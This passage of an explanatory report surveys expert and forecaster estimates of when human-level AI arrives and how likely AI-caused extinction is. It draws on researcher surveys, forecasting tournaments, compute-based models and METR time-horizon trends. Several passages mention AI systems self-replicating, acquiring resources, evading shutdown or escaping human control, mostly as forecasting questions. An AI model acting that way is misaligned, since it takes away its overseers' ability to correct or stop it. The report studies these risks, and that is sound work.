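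This is a strong reply to anyone who is certain the risk is close to zero. It doesn't establish 5%, or any other figure, because the weights are guesses too. Narayanan and Kapoor would also ask why the people who disagree deserve any weight. If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, nobody should adjust their beliefs without seeing evidence. The reply works to the extent that worried experts have their own reasons rather than just repeating what others in their field believe.

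### What record would answer the sceptics

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can make many of them and soon find out whether they were right. But they think the questions often measure the wrong thing. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They would prefer questions about AI's effects on jobs or military spending.

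To show convincingly that they can estimate risk, forecasters would need a record on several hundred questions about unlikely events, many of them about AI failures far less severe than a catastrophe. They would have to be more accurate than simple trend rules, explain their reasoning, and give much the same answer in percentages as in odds. Their accuracy would also have to correlate with a particular view of long-term risk, and so far it has not.

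A few such questions already exist. One is whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models, will conclude by 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put the chance of this at about 1%, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The tournament's next set of questions also resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

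*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which proposes reciprocal scoring, acknowledges that better forecasting methods may help only over the next one to five years. Over such periods, forecasters could build a good record of predicting whether AI systems escape control and how much damage they do. But that record would not test forecasts of whether a trillion dollars of damage would lead to the disempowerment of nearly everyone, a step on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed widely.

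## What researchers and forecasters say about arrival dates and extinction

Until forecasters build such a record, we can use their estimates to learn what informed people believe about AI, but not how dangerous it is. These beliefs are hard to compare because surveys have asked different groups different questions. Median estimates of the probability of a disaster caused by AI range from 0.12% to 25%, depending on who answered and what counted as a disaster.

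### When AI researchers expect machines to surpass people

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It contacts researchers who published at leading AI venues in the previous year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2022, 738 researchers took part, 17% of those contacted. In 2023, AI Impacts added four venues to the original two, and 2,778 researchers took part, 15% of those contacted.

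AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old.

The main question about dates concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage (such as sitting on a jury), and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt.

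The combined forecast in the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round.) The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, during which ChatGPT was launched.

Changes in the sample or the questions don't seem to explain why the forecast for the general milestone moved so far. Respondents from the two original conferences held much the same views in 2023 as the full group, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as almost identical to those of earlier rounds. Researchers revised their forecasts for specific achievements much less. For the 32 tasks included in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date moved only one year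 earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The general forecast may have moved so far partly because ChatGPT changed the mood, which would more easily influence a broad forecast than one about a specific task.

### How AI Impacts turns the answers into one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Half of them receive fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supply the years. The other half receive fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supply the probabilities. AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a curve with two adjustable parameters, and it starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability of arrival by year t on person i's curve, the combined forecast from N people is

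F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

and the published date is the year when F(t) reaches 50%.

Averaging people's probabilities gives a different date from averaging their years. Suppose three people give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, 2045 and 2120 respectively, and a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of arriving by 2045. The average probability for 2045 is 50%, so the combined date is 2045, whereas the average of the three years is 2067. If the third person answered 2500 instead of 2120, the average of the years would rise to 2193, but the combined date would move by only a few years because that person's probability for 2045 can't fall below zero.

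Because a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, it can't represent the view that there is a fair chance HLMI never arrives. The combined dates may therefore be somewhat too early.

The format of the question has a larger effect. In 2023, respondents who were asked to give years for set probabilities gave HLMI an even chance within 17 years, while those asked to give probabilities for set years gave it an even chance within 34. The published estimate of 2047 falls between these answers, which correspond to about 2040 and 2057. Even 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the move towards earlier dates does not depend on the format.

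The large sample in 2023 also made the estimate of the combined forecast more precise, which narrowed its confidence interval. Individual forecasts remained as scattered as before, so Grace and colleagues warn against reading the narrow interval as agreement.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asked a smaller group, 774 people in 2023, when all labour would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The dates by which researchers gave this a 50% chance were 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The 2024 date is 56 years later than the one researchers gave in the same survey for machines surpassing people at every task.

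The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour makes little sense if occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a surgeon does, so HLMI should bring full automation or come very close. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The labour question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate may well have led respondents to give later dates.

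AI Impacts' definition of HLMI is at least as demanding as full automation, so it is puzzling that survey respondents gave a much later date for full automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) can obscure this puzzle because it misdescribes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Under that definition, a much later date for full automation would be natural, since automating most professions is easier than automating all of them.

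The gap matters for the argument's first premise because, according to the answers about labour, full automation has only slightly more than an even chance of arriving this century, whereas HLMI reaches an even chance by 2042. The gap has narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, but the order of the questions still seems to shift the answers by decades.

In 2023, AI Impacts tried a third approach. It asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they started working in it, and projected that pace forward. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. This gives the earlier date some support, although machines that match people in the median area of AI would still fall short in many others.

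### What AI researchers say about extinction

In 2023, 1,321 of the respondents answered the question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment that Kauk later put to language models. Their median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the 2024 round, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%.

Opinion changed much less than the doubling of the median from 5% to 10% suggests. The mean rose by only about an eighth. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. In 2023, about 47% of respondents across three versions of the question gave at least 10%, just short of the half needed for a median of 10%. In 2024, 51% did.

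The survey question behind the 10% median has no deadline and counts disempowerment without deaths, so the median is not an estimate of extinction this century, though people often use it as one. Another version of the question, asked in 2023, covered only the next 100 years. In response to that version, 41% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% when there was no time limit.

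A third version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control future AI systems. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so its probability should be no higher than the probability for AI advances in general. The median answer in 2023 was higher, at 10%. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

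All respondents also answered a broader question, which asked them to assume that HLMI exists and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst category was 5% in every round from 2016 to 2023. The mean in 2023 was 9%, well below the 16.2% from a question that allowed for HLMI never arriving, although one might expect a risk that assumes HLMI exists to be higher. People seem to assign less probability to the worst outcome when they must also assign probabilities to good ones.

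Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Respondents in 2024 were split on what pace of progress would make them most hopeful, with 34% choosing faster than at present and 34% choosing slower.

### Whether the surveys are representative

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that the survey's question about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The article connects the survey to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with available resources and has become increasingly concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are both concerned about such risks, paid for the survey.

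Katja Grace, who led all four rounds, defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She pointed out that every respondent considered extinction-like outcomes in two different ways, and that the four wordings drew similar answers. This is a good reply to the suspicion that one leading phrase produced the result, but a weaker one to the broader objection, because all four wordings put extinction in the respondent's mind. AI Impacts also never gave researchers the examples of tiny probabilities that drastically lowered the public's estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment. Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might happen with researchers, though they think quantitative training would make the effect smaller.

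Non-response can bias any survey that 85% or 90% of people ignore. In 2023, 47% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If the true share among all researchers were 25%, then with a response rate of 15%, only about 21% of those who didn't answer could hold that view. Such a large difference is possible if worried people were much keener to take part, but AI Impacts made this less likely by keeping clues about the content out of its invitations and paying respondents. It also found that most groups responded at similar rates, and 95% of those who took part in 2023 finished the survey.

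The 2024 survey round probably includes too few researchers from frontier AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. Paying respondents can't fix this. Researchers at those companies may well expect human-level AI sooner than university researchers do, so the combined date might have been earlier if more of them had answered.

In the 2023 survey, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI will become smarter than people, and only 10.3% about its social effects. This is some evidence that campaigners did not flood the survey. It also means that most of the answers were quick opinions from machine learning specialists on a subject outside their specialty. Respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, which could mean that reflection raises the estimate or that worried people reflect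 more.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3% of the more than 4,000 AI researchers surveyed named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't necessarily conflict with other survey results, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something that is already happening. AI Impacts found a similar order of concerns in 2024, when 83% of respondents thought that false information spread with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and fewer than half said so about powerful systems with the wrong goals.

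### The 2022 tournament

AI Impacts asked many people for quick opinions, whereas participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had months to argue. They forecast alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and finally in mixed teams. Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 people who study existential risk in general among those who answered the question about AI.

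Experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts, 0.38% among superforecasters, 2% among nuclear and biological specialists, and 4.75% among general existential-risk experts.

These medians come from small samples. The 95% confidence interval is 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. The intervals describe how much each median might have changed if the institute had recruited other people of the same kind, but they do not measure how far the answers are from the truth.

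AI experts put the probability of a global catastrophe from AI, meaning the death of more than 10% of people, at 12%, and superforecasters put it at 2.13%. Dividing each group's median for extinction by these figures gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought it was that such a catastrophe would cause extinction. The result is about one in four for AI experts and a little under one in five for superforecasters. The groups were therefore fairly close on what would happen after a global catastrophe began, but they differed by a factor of almost six on whether AI would cause one, which accounts for most of the eightfold gap in their extinction estimates. They seem to have disagreed much less about the physical difficulty of killing the last survivors, which RAND's researchers examined.

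### Why further discussion changed so little

Participants in the tournament might have kept their views because they had too many other questions to answer. The institute's adversarial collaboration, reported in 2024, avoided this problem by having 22 people work only on AI. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among specialists who were worried about AI and 0.12% in the other group, which consisted mostly of superforecasters. The two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them at length and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the two sides together.

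Neither side moved much, and even the best of these questions promised to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

This is partly because of how estimates change with evidence. The sceptics gave a 1% chance that AI systems would be found able to evade shutdown by 2030, and such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Without it, they should lower their estimate only to about 0.09%, because they already expected no such finding. Even if the finding came, they would remain 19 percentage points below the other group. For the two groups to agree, the worried group would have to move most, but a few years without such findings would reassure them only a little if they think the greatest danger lies after 2030.

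The two groups were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. The sceptics expected change to be slow and people to have time to respond. No result before 2030 can give either group much evidence about the later decades of this century.

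### The expert panel's dates

The institute now surveys computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, a project it introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Because it questions the same people repeatedly, it can see when individuals change their minds, whereas AI Impacts could only compare different samples taken years apart.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports the answers the panel gave when the institute asked about AGI that April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they do, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

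The median date is conditional on AGI arriving, which is easy to overlook. Someone who sees an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and whose median date is 2050 if that happens, sees only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Their overall median is later than 2050, so reports that experts "expect AGI in 2050" make the panel sound more confident than it is.

The definition is also demanding, because AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A system that made excellent mathematicians and programmers redundant but remained a mediocre negotiator would not count. But the definition excludes manual work, so robots' inability to repair a boiler would delay HLMI but not AGI. The panel's 2050 and AI Impacts' 2042 are therefore dates for different milestones, and the gap between them does not mean that the panel is eight years more cautious.

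When a panel vote settles the question, forecasters have to predict both the technology and whether their colleagues will recognise it. If people keep disagreeing about what counts, the date could fall years after the technology arrives. Forecasts of such votes can also mislead readers. On an earlier question, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario, then reworded it after critics objected. Someone who is sure that 23% of voters will choose an option thinks it has almost no chance of winning a majority.

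The panel's experts also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that in 2025 a quarter of them gave an 81% chance or more that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. If mathematicians accept the solution that OpenAI announced in September 2026, the second group's estimates will have been too low, and AI will have solved a problem fourteen years before the deadline.

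### People who work on AI safety

The highest estimates come from people who work on AI safety. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or disempowerment and expected AGI by 2033. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit, a small event for leaders in the field.

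Readers of the results pointed out that this group selects for people with high concern, which can greatly raise its median risk estimate. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 computer scientists, 900 put the risk at 2% and 100 put it at 30%. If one in five of the more worried scientists takes up AI safety but only one in a hundred of the rest does, the safety field will have 20 people at 30% and 9 at 2%. Its median will be 30%, although the median of all 1,000 is 2% and those who changed fields learned nothing new by doing so. One reader thought selection probably also affects the group's estimates of arrival dates, though less strongly, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to start working on its safety.

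AI researchers are self-selected too. People who doubt that AI will matter much are less likely to make a career of it, and people who think it will kill everyone may refuse to build it, so AI researchers as a whole could lean towards early dates and low risks. Neither group is a neutral sample of people who understand the subject, and a neutral sample would include many who had never studied the risk.

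Selection is even clearer in a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard. Before the event began, attendees answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment. Their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers attributed the difference largely to who chose to attend, the changes to the question and the two years of progress between the surveys.

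Interviews also may not represent what insiders as a group think. In a series that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its twelve speakers through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative, so the interviews show that some serious researchers hold such views but not how many do.

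### What counts as a catastrophe

A survey that sets a low threshold for disaster can produce a high probability even if its respondents weren't selected for being worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Its 272 experts estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if no further safeguards were added.

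A loss of $100 billion is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina and a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. A bad enough cyberattack could cause a larger loss without killing anyone. This outcome is so much milder than extinction that the estimate can easily be consistent with the tournament's, even though it looks more alarming because it covers five years and the tournament's ran to 2100. An expert could give a 10% chance of such a loss by 2031 and a 0.1% chance of extinction by 2100. The estimate is also higher because it assumes no further safeguards, and developers and governments will probably add some.

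Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the cybersecurity site Cybernews also asked about "catastrophe" in a survey of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. That share is close to AI Impacts' 51%, but the two figures are hard to compare if respondents were thinking of a disaster smaller than extinction. They answered a month after Coxon's resignation, when the danger was constantly in the news. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

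The answers about AGI show how much a date can depend on a definition. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of respondents said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. About two thirds therefore placed it no later than 2031, decades before the panel's median for a much stricter definition. Yet 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of the sample must have given both answers. Those respondents either expect the breakthrough very soon or did not consider the two questions together.

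The table gives the main figures with the outcome that each group considered. The probabilities are medians.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI; of full automation of labour | 2047; 2116 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI; of full automation of labour | 2042; 2098 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists; median year if they do | 80%; 2050 |
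| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Arrival of AGI | 2033 |
| AI researchers, 2023 and 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5%; 10% |
| AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3%; 0.38% |
| AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12%; 2.13% |
| Worried and sceptical groups, adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20%; 0.12% |
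| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | 25% |
| Experts in the Delphi study, 2026 | A million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, no further safeguards | 10% |

Only the tournament's question isolates extinction from AI by 2100, but it was asked four years ago and few AI specialists answered it. The surveys of thousands of AI researchers combine extinction with disempowerment, so estimating their view of extinction alone requires a guess about how much of the 5% or 10% comes from futures in which people survive but lack control. If that share is half, the 2024 median falls to 5%, close to the 3% from the tournament's AI experts. Excluding outcomes after 2100 would bring it closer still.

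## Projecting the arrival date from compute, past progress and task length

Several researchers have used stated assumptions to calculate a date for human-level AI. They base their calculations on how long people have tried to build it without success, how much computing power it might need, or how quickly AI systems are improving. Anyone who doubts a result can change an assumption and see how far the date moves. Surveys don't allow this because they record the dates people expect but not how they arrived at them.

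### An estimate from decades of failure

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since about 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) developed a way for someone who knows only that they have not succeeded yet to estimate when they will. He forecast AGI, which he defined as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

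The method adapts a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events with little or no history. Each year counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If every value of that chance is equally likely at the start, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that this amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which keeps the probability of something that has never happened above zero.

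Laplace's rule is far too optimistic about hard projects. It would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The estimate also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-year chance, f, chosen by looking at other ambitious projects. The rule then becomes

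P(success next year | n years of failure) = 1 / (1/f + n)

With his central value of f = 1/300 and 70 years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/370, or about 0.27%. For a longer period, one multiplies the yearly chances of failure and subtracts the product from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

P(success within m years) = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

There are 74 years from 2027 through 2100, so the chance of AGI this century is 74/443, or about 17%, before considering any evidence about what current systems can do.

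The seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance of success only from 0.33% to 0.27%, because someone who starts with f = 1/300 expects to wait 299 years for an even chance of success. The choice of f has a much larger effect.

| First-year chance, f | Chance next year after 70 failures | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1.4% | 51% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 17% |
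| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 6% |

Davidson favoured values of f between 1/1000 and 1/100, but called all his arguments for that range fairly weak. One argument used eleven major achievements in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. That median alone would suggest an f of about 1/76, but the list leaves out projects that never succeeded. Another argument was that technologies with an effect on work comparable to AGI's have appeared less than once a century, which suggests an f below 1/100.

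A year may also be the wrong unit for a trial, because far more people work on AI now than in 1970. Davidson therefore counted each 1% increase in the total years of research as a trial, and then each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest system. With the central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using research effort and 15% using computing power. He combined these methods, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The estimate for 2100 was 5% with less optimistic assumptions and 35% with more optimistic ones.

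The method's main weakness is that it doesn't account for how close researchers are to succeeding. In 2021, Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 it probably makes them too low, because the rule counts 2026, like 1976, as one more year of failure. The estimate is still a good answer to someone who regards human-level AI this century as fantasy, because 17% is far from zero and doesn't depend on any claim about chatbots.

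### From computing power to a date

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called "Bio Anchors", uses evidence about how AI works. It assumes that developers could train a transformative system with roughly the methods of 2020 if they had enough computing power. Cotra pictured such a system as able to do almost everything remote workers can do.

She first estimated how much computation the training would take, using several comparisons with biology. One was the computing capacity of a human brain, and another was all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted these by plausibility. She then projected how much computation developers could afford each year, from their willingness to spend, the price of computing, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a given result. Developers reach the target when what they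 can afford catches up with what they need:

years to wait = log(computation needed / computation available now) / log(yearly growth factor)

The largest language model of 2020, GPT-3, took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose a human-level system would need a trillion times as much. If effective computation, which combines hardware and algorithmic progress, grows 3.6-fold a year, that system would arrive about 22 years after 2020, in 2042. At 10.7-fold a year, it would take under 12 years and arrive in about 2032.

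In 2020, Cotra's median estimate for the arrival date was about 2050. In Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she moved it to about 2040 and raised the probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The first reason she listed was that she had come to think AI would only need to automate most AI research, because the automated researchers could soon build systems that do the rest. Such an AI might not need to learn entirely new skills efficiently, which she expected to be expensive to train. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and AI had beaten forecasters' expectations on several benchmarks.

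Part of the ten-year change therefore came from forecasting an easier milestone. Cotra also worried about biases in both directions. She might have revised too little, because a large change would make her earlier view look less reasonable. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, which could have pushed her to revise too much.

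Even the revised date now looks late to many people who follow the subject. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the error mainly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She predicted the growth in spending and the fall in computing prices fairly well, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. As a result, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

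Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match an early system called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. She adjusted this downwards because progress on a narrow, well-defined task might overstate progress towards a general system. Her figure would have been far too low even without the adjustment. She said she had spent less time on this input than on the others.

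In 2023, Davidson published an extension of Cotra's model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development. Its median arrival date was 2043. John Crox put newer growth figures into it in 2025, which moved the date to 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten. This supports the general approach, although a model is easier to correct once the answers are known.

The growth rate affects the projected date more than the biological comparisons do. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a thousandfold error in the computation needed moves the date by only about three years. But all such estimates assume that enough computation will produce human-level AI, and Cotra gave that only an 80% chance in 2020. She also treated important growth rates as single numbers, not ranges. Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that this made her model overconfident. Under the model, AI had less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as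 many people now expect.

### METR's time horizon

Another way to project a date is to measure what AI systems can do and extend the trend. The best-known measure is the time horizon, published by METR. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems try the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the estimated length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half the time. METR also publishes a horizon for an 80% success rate, which is shorter. A system with a one-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

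If the horizon doubles every D months, the time needed to get from the present horizon to a target is

wait = D × log₂(target / present horizon)

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projected that 80% reliability on month-long tasks was four years away, assuming that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 170 days. That is between eight and nine doublings. The same number would take less than three years at four months each, and just over two years at 89 days each.

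These doubling times all have some support. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) used medians of 4 months for Daniel Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Eli Lifland, down from 5.5 months for both.

The strongest models of 2026 are too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A system that passes nearly all the long tasks in a test could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. Forecasts that extend the trend beyond that point therefore start from an uncertain current value.

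Nobody knows what time horizon a system would need to replace programmers, either. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the projected date forward by about six months.

Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will become faster, which can matter more than the target task length. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon doubles ten times in 40 months, growing from one day to about a thousand. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon passes every finite length within the same 40 months. A few years of data aren't enough to reliably tell the two curves apart.

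### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project uses such trends to forecast when AI will reach particular milestones. Its main milestone is the automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone, AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is much closer to human-level AI.

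According to the AI Futures Project, in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median arrival date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had seen results for new models and now thought time horizons were doubling faster. Their median dates for AI that matches top experts also became about a year and a half earlier.

By August, the AI Futures Project thought time horizons were too weak a basis for the whole forecast, so it added a method that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21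 months, and puts the automated coder's arrival at about May 2028.

The current speed-up from AI is uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated in April 2026 that AI made them four times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier, but the two surveys covered different groups and people may overestimate their own speed-up. METR measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true speed-up is 1.2 instead of 2, the projected date moves from May 2028 to May 2029. Keeping the speed-up at 2 but lengthening the doubling time to ten months moves the date to early 2030.

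The group's third method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they expect once an automated coder exists.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledged a possible unconscious bias towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his inputs for the full one. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if a separate team had used each method.

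The forecasters also use their judgement to correct for what the model leaves out. Brendan Halstead reduced the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later because suitable training data may run short and because an earlier model had been too optimistic. That model had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, while he had forecast 2030, which he still thought more realistic. The August forecasts were only slightly earlier than those in April.

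The forecasts changed much more in November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and on 5 November METR reported that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027.

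That was a sharp reversal from February, when *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that figure to 75% in July. The new forecast is for when AI becomes a superhuman researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All six authors now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. An automated coder should come no later, since a system that can replace a company's researchers can presumably replace its programmers.

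Others made smaller changes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were reacting to news they should already have taken into account, because AI companies had been describing their faster progress for months.

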